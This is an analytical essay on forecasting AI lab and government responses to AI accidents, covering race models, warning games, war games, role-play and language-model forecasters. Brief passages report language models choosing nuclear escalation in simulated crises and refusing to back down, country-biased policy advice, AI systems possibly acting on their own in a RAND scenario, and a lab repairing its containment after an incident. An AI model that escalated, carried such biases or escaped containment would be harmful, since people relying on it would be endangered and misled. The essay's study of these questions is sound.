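|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 7.5 |

After six months, the real gap has tripled, but the measured gap has grown by only half. This assumes the lab releases every model immediately. If it holds models back for a few months, the measured gap could stay flat or even shrink while the real gap grows.

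Anthropic's public filing of 10 November would have given a Chinese analyst one clear warning without any spying. In it, the company said it expected AI to double the pace of its progress, but did not say when.

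## What do models of AI races predict, and do people behave that way?

Each lab's best move depends on what it expects the others to do, so even an analyst in Beijing who had measured the gap with the American labs perfectly would not know what those labs would do next. Game theory studies such choices. Researchers have modeled technology races for decades, and several models of the AI race appeared in the second half of 2026. Their predictions are precise but often conflict.

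### How sure does a lab have to be?

Suppose two labs must each choose, once and at the same time, whether to slow down or race. The letters show how much each outcome is worth to the first lab.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | a | c |
| Lab races | b | d |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow with probability q, then slowing is worth qa + (1 − q)c on average and racing is worth qb + (1 − q)d. Slowing is the better choice when

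q > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)),

provided that a is greater than b and d is greater than c. The difference d − c is what the lab loses by being the only one to slow. The difference a − b is what it gains by joining a rival that has slowed.

Suppose a lab's payoff is 10 if both labs slow, 8 if it races while its rival slows, 0 if it slows while its rival races, and 4 if both race. The lab should slow only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to do the same. A lab that puts the chance at 60% will race, and so will a rival that thinks the same way, although each would get 10 instead of 4 if both slowed.

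If an accident convinces the lab that racing is more dangerous than it had thought, b might fall to 4 and d to 1, which would lower the threshold to 14%. If a jump in capability instead makes getting ahead more valuable, b might rise to 9.5, which would raise the threshold to 89%.

| Situation | a | b | c | d | Chance of the rival slowing that the lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shock | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
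| An accident makes racing look dangerous | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 14% |
| A capability jump makes a lead more valuable | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 4 | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No chance is high enough |

The record of 2026 leaves open whether a rival with no accident of its own would follow a pause 5% or 30% of the time. A lab whose threshold is 67% should race in either case, but a lab whose threshold is 14% should race if the figure is 5% and pause if it is 30%.

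The numbers in the last row come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who use them in *Against racing to AGI* to set out a view they reject. On that view, racing scores one point more than slowing if the rival slows and two points more if the rival races, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They argue that these payoffs for racing are too high because racing would raise the risk of catastrophe even for the winner. They also argue that a country should not treat its rival's choice as fixed, since it can influence that choice through cooperation or careful deterrence.

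*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to hope that accidents will slow a race. In its model the loser gets almost nothing, so a limited disaster does little to relieve the pressure to deploy first, unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. In the table, a lab that regards losing as no better than a disaster values both at 0. Racing against a racing rival still offers some chance of winning safely, so d stays above c however dangerous the race becomes. A disaster may even speed up the race if a player rates its own chances above its rival's.

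Beijing's refusal of Amodei's terms in September fits the last row of the table if Beijing valued a mutual slowdown less than carrying on while the Americans slowed. But a forecaster can easily choose payoffs that fit a refusal after it has happened. Forecasters can't directly observe how much the State Council values a mutual slowdown, and a small change in one payoff can turn a 67% threshold into one that can't be met. They also need the rival's estimate of q, its belief about what the first lab will do, which may be as hard to discover as the rival's plans.

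The formula is useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two analysts disagree over whether Google would follow a pause, they can check whether they differ on Google's payoffs or on how likely Google thinks the pause is to last.

### When rivals doubt a warning, and when they believe it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it limited access to the model while defenders fixed them. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Rivals often suspect that a warning is self-serving, since a lab may gain by persuading everyone else to be careful.

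*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) includes the suspicion in a game between two labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting danger, and decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab. If a lab shares evidence selectively to exaggerate a danger, its rival learns to trust the evidence less.

A competitor's warning is weaker evidence of danger if the competitor would be likely to publish it even if the danger were not real. As an invented example, suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real. An honest competitor would publish a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a warning then raises the lab's estimate from 20% to 69%. If the competitor would publish a warning 80% of the time even without a real danger, because warnings help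 it, the same warning raises the estimate only to 22%, so the lab has learned almost nothing and would be right not to react.

The game has a second trap, in which fear of losing its place in the race leads each lab to raise the level of risk at which it would act. These thresholds can become so high that even compelling warnings do not lead the labs to act together. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, which it justified by pointing to competitors, looks much like this. So does the absence of any joint limit by early December, after a summer of accidents.

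In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself. Of the paper's predictions, this is the one that events in 2026 support best. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic could look for similar incidents in its own records, and it later paused. China's ministries dismissed a prediction about swarms of AI agents, but nobody could yet check that prediction. If the model is right, Chinese developers should become more receptive as their own systems reach the abilities in question, which might take only a few months. However, the labs that can check a warning soonest are also the closest competitors and have the most to gain from ignoring it.

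A forecaster putting numbers into this model would need to know how often a lab would exaggerate and how often its rival expects it to. Neither figure is available, and a lab would have good reason to mislead anyone who asked.

A rival may also speed up because it believes a warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence helps defenders, but it also suggests that the lab is technically advanced, since advanced projects produce such evidence more often. In the paper's worked example, 70% of labs with such evidence are advanced, and a rival benefits from speeding up if it thinks the lab behind a warning is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

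If every lab with evidence published it, the rival would always speed up. But advanced labs lose more when the rival speeds up, so they publish less often (18% of them do, compared with 28% of other labs). This lowers the share of advanced labs among those that publish to exactly 60%, where the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

Ding then let labs warn defenders through a channel the rival cannot see, and the rate at which the rival chases public warnings fell to 8%. If the rate were any higher, all the advanced labs would switch to the private channel, and public warnings would come only from labs not worth chasing.

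Some of this matches what happened in 2026. Anthropic withheld METR's most informative evidence because it might speed up other developers, the same fear that keeps the advanced labs in Ding's model quiet. The labs also took their findings about weaknesses in current codes to the US government rather than the public, though they would have done so anyway to keep the findings from hackers. The clearest case of a rival reacting is OpenAI, which by its own account began working on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But OpenAI was responding to a rumour of progress, and solving equations does not carry the danger that Ding had in mind.

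Soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI widened its programme for giving trusted cybersecurity users access to its models, but the programme had been running since February. Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's schedule.

The worked example also shows a limit on forecasting. The rival is indifferent between its options, so its choice is in effect a weighted coin toss. A forecaster who knew every payoff and answered 61% each time would expect a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Real labs don't choose at random, but their choices may depend on details that no outsider could learn, such as which team has spare computing power that week.

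### A leader that stops and a follower that does not

In the models described so far, labs make one or two moves. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, moves forward at a constant speed between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm gets further above it. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

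When one firm is ahead, the equilibrium that they call pacing (an equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone) goes as follows:

1. The follower races until it catches up.
2. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, which may be no distance at all.
3. It then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up.
4. Once the firms are level, both wait for safety if they are still above it, and then move forward at the speed of safety.

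If safety is too far behind at the start, waiting costs too much and the leader races on for ever.

Whether pacing can last depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh sum up in a single rate, the effective hazard. Call it h. Let g be the speed of safety, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Then there are three cases:

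| Effective hazard | What can happen |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last |
| h between the two limits | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless is not |

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A shock that raised h from 0.4 to 0.9 would make pacing possible but not certain. At h = 0.9, a leader that slows against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5% less than if it had also raced. If the rival is willing to pace once it has caught up, the leader earns more by slowing than by racing.

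In the middle range, then, even a forecaster who knew all the payoffs could not say whether the firms would race or pace, because the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A change in expectations can be enough to change the outcome. This is a reason to take statements such as Altman's and Hassabis's support for Amodei's essay a little more seriously than their lack of commitments would suggest.

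The 2026 pauses fit the pattern of a leader stopping while a follower continues. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have two of the strongest public models, are the only developers known to have paused training, while Chinese developers some months behind announced nothing. OpenAI ended its September pause once it had repaired its containment, which could be described as safety catching up. But each lab paused after an accident of its own, whereas the model's only accident is a disaster that ends the game. Safety in the model also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but OpenAI had engineers work on safeguards during its pauses.

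Nobody can measure h or g, and researchers do not agree on what the safety threshold is or how fast it moves. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of change, with faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favouring pacing.

It also predicts that secrecy can undermine pacing. Suppose firms see each other's progress only when an AI model is released, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races throughout the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond. With g = 0.5 and a four-month delay, roughly how long Anthropic held back Mythos, the lead is worth two months of racing. In the middle range, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough, so shortening it should help. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of evaluators such as METR working inside the labs, an arrangement OpenAI began to try out in November.

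In an illustrative model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one lab's restraint does not slow the race at all, because each of the other labs gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Three racing labs get through the takeoff period, in which AI progress becomes very rapid, in 18 months. A common rule on how much they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. The model therefore predicts that one lab's pause does not change its rivals' chances of slowing down. No developer has publicly stopped because a competitor did, which fits that prediction, but there have been too few cases to rule out a modest effect.

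The models also differ on the effects of competition. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. According to UChicago Harris (2026), a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn finds that competition can make the race less dangerous, depending on incentives and market structure.

### Is it safer to know how close the rival is?

Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it lets a firm catch a rival that breaks away. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that transparency can also do harm. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous technology. Each decides how much of its research capability to devote to safety, which reduces its performance in the race. The winner uses the technology, and if it has skimped on safety, there may be a disaster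 that hurts both.

The result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When the race is not very decisive, luck matters so much that cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful. In a perfectly decisive race, the state with the better performance always wins.

In that extreme case the leader uses its lead to work on safety. Let a gap of 1 equal all the work needed to make the technology safe, and suppose that losing to the rival destroys 90% of the prize. If both states know that the gap is at least 0.9, the leader can make the technology fully safe and still win. If they know that it is 0.3, the leader does only a third of the safety work, and the chance of disaster is 67%. At a gap of 0.1 the chance is 89%. The race becomes safer when the states learn that the gap is large,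 but much more dangerous when they learn that it is small.

Averaged over all possible gaps in capability, a race is safer when states know each other's capability than when they keep it secret, unless the race is very decisive. In the worked example, secrecy becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins about 65% of the time.

They illustrate the model with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Open information would probably have calmed that race. But after Sputnik, Washington realized that the Soviet Union was closer than it had thought, and a race followed. South Africa assembled six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals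 into building their own. These cases explain the model but do not test it, and each has other possible explanations.

Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead, which resembles the idea of a leader using its lead to be more cautious. If other labs think the same way, an estimate that Chinese models are three months behind gives American labs room for about three months of caution, and each new estimate that shrinks the gap should shorten their pauses. This prediction is testable, but the pauses of 2026 were all too short to test it.

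The two models give different predictions about the effect of the perplexity scores that OpenAI decided to publish and Anthropic released in December. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the scores should make restraint easier, because labs would find out sooner if a rival broke away. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, they could make things worse if they show that the leading labs are nearly level in a decisive race. The predictions differ because firms in the first model can respond later to a rival's move, while states in the second choose only once. Labs interact repeatedly, which favours the first prediction, unless one of them believes that the next AI model will decide the race.

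Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that this belief about decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest looking at how certain the people involved sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and secrecy and spending had grown. Applying the same approach to AI would mean reading statements by chief executives, who have commercial reasons to sound certain.

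### What volunteers did in a laboratory race

All these models assume that players work out their best move. To see how people behave in a race, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 online volunteers for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each volunteer played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned the company more in that round, whatever its rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize worth £2, but it could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had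 chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe most of the time: in 64.0% of rounds when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers predicted before collecting the data that the 90% group would play safer than the 60% group, but it did not. Volunteers who liked gambling in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

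The theory predicted the volunteers' behaviour less well than it might seem. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated which of four simple strategies would be stable in equilibrium. At 10% and 60%, it was to start with Unsafe, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. That implies a clear change in behaviour between 60% and 90%, but the volunteers showed none. Both of those groups had a lower figure than the 10% group, but this is weak evidence that danger matters at all. The researchers added the 10% group later, and some 69% of its members were South African, against 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis allowed for such differences, the gap could have been due to chance.

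The best predictor of a volunteer's choice was the rival's previous choice. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that the volunteer would choose it were about 2.3 times as high. For a volunteer who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 70%.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. Being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After rounds in which both had chosen Unsafe, the player in front was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers also looked for these patterns after their planned predictions had failed,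 which makes false positives more likely. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a Chinese lab will do.

The copying result is more useful because the effect is larger and held up in every version of the main analysis. Volunteers whose rivals had played Safe were also more likely to play Safe themselves. If labs behaved like the volunteers, a forecaster who gave a rival a 10% chance of slowing after a competitor carried on should give it about a 20% chance after a competitor slowed. That would contradict Gan's model, in which the two chances are equal. But volunteers with a few pounds at stake and no shareholders are in a very different position from chief executives, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

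The volunteers also saw their rival's last move after every round. By contrast, in August 2026 Anthropic had stopped part of its training for weeks before anyone outside knew, so no rival could have copied the pause during that time.

The experiment also had no shock. Each player's risk built up separately and could cause a disaster only for a winner, at the end, so nobody saw a competitor have an accident midway, and one player's recklessness could not cause a disaster for both. The experiment would be much closer to the summer of 2026 if one company's setback became public in the fourth round and the other had to decide what to do next.

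## Do war games, role-play and machine forecasters do better?

The organisers of a war game can surprise players with a crisis halfway through, which Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did not do. The best-documented game about AI rivalry is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses any two policy actions it can think of and decides how to spend its research effort. The teams commit to their moves without seeing one another's and may keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget.

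*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, companies generally raced, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and governments reacted late. Companies seldom cooperated unless a government made them, and players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it.

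Some of this resembles 2026, when the two governments agreed on an incident channel at a summit while the labs set no joint limits. But none of the twelve recurring storylines the facilitators list is about a company halting its own training after an accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### Why a war game does not give a probability

The share of the 43 games in which companies raced would not be the probability of a real race. The game's rules set each team's conditions for winning, so its designers partly decided how attractive racing would be. The facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report what happened "often" or "usually" instead of giving counts.

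The players were also quite unlike the people they played. Most came from groups already interested in AI, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk. Twenty-one games were held in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight were entirely online. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other, and a team in Britain playing China's State Council has a much harder job.

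War games are better at revealing moves that a planner has overlooked. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was one of the most common events in Intelligence Rising. A lab planning a pause might expect rivals either to pause too or to race ahead, and not consider that they could use the time to steal the paused model.

In "Robot Insurgency", a game scenario that the RAND Corporation described in a 2025 report in its *Infinite Potential* series, players act as senior American security officials after a wave of cyberattacks whose source is unclear. The response they favoured depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or AI systems acting on their own. This suggests that forecasters should consider whom Washington will blame before predicting what it will do. Forecasters can learn little about Beijing from the game, because the players were all on the American side.

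### Students against game theorists

Role-play can also be a forecasting method, with a question, a list of possible answers and a score. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, developed his tests from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. In Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, each participant read a description of one role and stayed in that role throughout. The participants then read an account of a real dispute with the names disguised, formed groups with one person in each role, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Groups usually had between half an hour and an hour, and each group's decision was its forecast.

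Green gave the same material to game theorists and to students who used only their own judgement. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight disputes. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched what happened.

| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
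|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and state funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
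| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The game theorists did no better than the students, and game theorists with more experience did no better than those with less. The role-players, who were also mostly students, forecast more accurately than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If each method were equally likely to do better in any one dispute, that would happen once in 256 times. The most common answer from the role-playing groups was right in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists.

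Only one of the eight disputes was between governments. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a dam it had built on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called them together. Participants had to forecast whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released more water, which nine of the ten role-playing groups and six of the eight game theorists forecast correctly. If the two methods were equally good, chance would give the role-players at least this large a lead about 40% of the time, so this case alone does not show that role-play works better for conflicts between states.

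### What is wrong with the experiments

The game theorists Green recruited may not have used much game theory. He emailed 558 of them for the first study, and 21 returned usable answers without being paid. He found no evidence that any had built a formal model, so he tested the opinions of game theorists rather than the theory. He acknowledged this limitation and the small sample of eight disputes.

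The small sample matters a good deal. In 2002 the game theorists averaged 37% over six disputes, clearly better than the students' 28%. Green later dropped one dispute because only one side of it had taken part, and the game theorists' average fell to 28%. The role-players' average fell only from 64% to 61%.

Some critics suggested that the first set of disputes did not suit game theorists, so Green added three disputes of the types that game theorists had written about, including the Euphrates dispute. The game theorists improved, forecasting these correctly 39% of the time, but the role-players were right 63% of the time.

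In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the biases in Green's design favoured game theory, which would make role-play's real advantage even larger. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since four of the six original disputes came from his own experiments. Another critic, Bolton, objected that nobody can design a good role-play without some game theory, according to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). This seems right, at least about deciding which parties to include, but a forecaster can use game theory for that and still let people act out the roles.

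A more serious weakness for anyone forecasting responses to AI incidents is that the lists of possible decisions were mostly written after the disputes had ended, and in all but two cases the writer could have known what was decided. After an AI accident, nobody can be sure that the list includes the decision that will be made. In September 2026, a list that offered Beijing only "accept the slowdown" and "refuse it" would have left out the incident channel.

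### Thinking like the rival is not enough

The most useful of these findings for an intelligence agency may be that people who imagined a rival's point of view did little better than guessing. Agencies tell analysts to do this, and Green and Armstrong call it role thinking. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates used it to forecast nine disputes. The experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, against 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same disputes were right 60% of the time.

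This may help to explain why Kent's analysts misjudged Khrushchev over Cuba. An analyst working alone has to imagine how each side will respond to the other. In a role-play, a second person pushes back, and the players may reach an outcome neither expected.

Organisations can also ignore a role-play that turns out to be right. In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing generators. They behaved so differently from how they expected real competitors to behave that the company disregarded the exercise. One of its managers told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) cites an exercise in which senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better. The president chose limited bombing,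 and it failed. Supporters of role-play remember these stories, but nobody has collected the cases in which a role-play misled the people who ran it.

### A bargaining model at the CIA

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, used a calculation instead of role-players. The CIA used his model, under the name Policon, from the 1980s, and later had its own program called FACTIONS. An analyst lists everyone with a say in a decision and gives each of them three numbers: their position on a scale, how much influence they have, and how much they care about the issue (salience). Each player's weight is their influence multiplied by their salience, and the starting forecast is the position with half the total weight on either side.

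In this invented example, the question is how far Beijing would limit AI training after an accident, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete stop).

| Player | Position | Influence | Salience before the accident | Weight before | Salience after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 5 | 30 | 100% | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Industry ministry | 10 | 60 | 80% | 48 | 80% | 48 |
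| Party leadership | 30 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 100% | 100 |
| Safety advisers | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |

Before the accident, the total weight is 148. Counting up from the lowest position, the halfway point, which is the forecast, falls at 10, the industry ministry's position. The accident makes the leadership pay full attention, which raises the total weight to 198 and moves the forecast to the leadership's position, 30, even though nobody has changed their mind.

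The program then simulates rounds of bargaining. In each round, it calculates what each player could gain by pressing each of the others, and the weaker players concede. This repeats until the positions settle. A later version adds a fourth number for how much a player values reaching an agreement over sticking to its position. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, found no clear statement of the model in the open literature and had to piece one together from scattered publications.

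Most of the evidence for the model's accuracy comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. He told the Hoover Institution that the agency had tested it on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it right 90% of the time. *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) cites Feder for the same accuracy in more than 1,200 tests. The questions included what policy Beijing would adopt towards Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank, who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, and whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed.

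Green pointed out that the experts who supplied the numbers were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that Green had left out half of Feder's finding. The model and the experts had both predicted the right direction 90% of the time, but the model had been exactly right in about 60% of cases and the experts only half as often, and the model was right when the two disagreed.

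Philip Tetlock thought the 90% figure might be no more impressive than forecasting no rain in Phoenix. He also suspected that the model was mostly averaging the experts' opinions. Averaging can make forecasts much more accurate, as it did for the British analysts in Mandel and colleagues' experiment.

Bueno de Mesquita answered by testing his model against a rule that nothing would change. Using only data from 1980, he forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. His model was more accurate after about 1990, but the rule did better for most of the first ten years. He argues that the model predicted changes before they happened. His data were also crude and left out domestic politics. The model's weak early results matter for AI forecasting, where the question may be what a rival will do within six months of an accident.

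The model has a better record on European Union decisions, where negotiators are known and meet to settle a stated question. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) reported in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* that it beat its competitors in a 1994 study, lost to some of them in a harder test in 2006, and beat most of them again in a new version. He also accepted that another team's newer model might be better. But Brussels is far more open than Beijing. In the invented example above, the forecast moved from 10 to 30 because the analyst guessed that an accident would double the leadership's attention, and someone who could reliably make that guess would already have answered most of the question.

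### Language models as forecasters

A language model can directly answer thousands of forecasting questions in an afternoon. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Models had already passed the general public. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. Forecasts made in 2025 about AI's abilities mostly turned out too low, so the best models have probably matched superforecasters by now, or come close.

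That would make them very good general forecasters, but many of ForecastBench's questions are about share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes, which have long records to learn from. Governments and labs have responded to only a few AI shocks, most of them since July 2026. The training data of a model trained before that summer would have included almost nothing about labs pausing, and the model might well have given the same 2.5% as Metaculus forecasters.

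### Language models as governments

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play national leaders against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model gave way, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive as a deadline approached.

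Payne had no human players to compare the models with, and a scenario about a nuclear crisis makes nuclear moves more likely. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same war game, about a crisis between the United States and China, with 214 national security experts and with language models. People and models largely agreed on the overall approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and how much more depended on the model and its instructions. This evidence comes from one game and from models that are now more than two years old.

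When forecasting a rival, a model bias that varies by country is worse than a general bias toward escalation, which a forecaster could correct for. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* benchmark. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A lab that asked such a model how Beijing would respond to a pause might get a reassuring answer because the question named China.

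Models could in principle play every part in a role-play at little expense, with thousands of groups negotiating overnight, but Lamparth and colleagues' results are discouraging here too. When a model simulated a discussion among team members, the conversation had a "farcical harmony", and telling it that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Green's method seems to work because people in different roles disagree. Newer models may argue better, but nobody can test them fairly on Green's eight disputes, because his papers, which include the answers, are probably in their training data.

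### Which method has faced a question like this?

None of the four has a scored record on how a lab or government responds to an AI shock. The war games cover this subject but haven't been scored, and most of the thousands of scored forecasts by language models are about other subjects. Bueno de Mesquita's model has been used on more foreign policy decisions than the others. He has published at least one set of forecasts in the conditional form needed here, on what Pakistan would do about the Taliban and al-Qaeda at different levels of American troop commitment. He assessed these forecasts himself and found them quite accurate.

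Role-play comes closest in a controlled test, in which ten groups acted out the Euphrates dispute. It is also easy enough to try on the question that the record of 2026 leaves open, which is whether a rival with no accident of its own would follow a pause. If the true chance of the rival following were 5%, there would be about a 60% chance that all ten groups ended with the rival carrying on. If it were 30%, that chance would be only 3%. Green needed about six people for each role-play forecast in his first study, so a lab could run the test with sixty people in an afternoon.

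The arithmetic holds only if the groups' errors are independent. If all sixty players have the same mistaken idea of what the State Council wants, running more groups will only repeat the mistake. Giving the Chinese roles to people who have worked in Chinese ministries may not correct it, as Kent's imitation Kremlin staff suggests.
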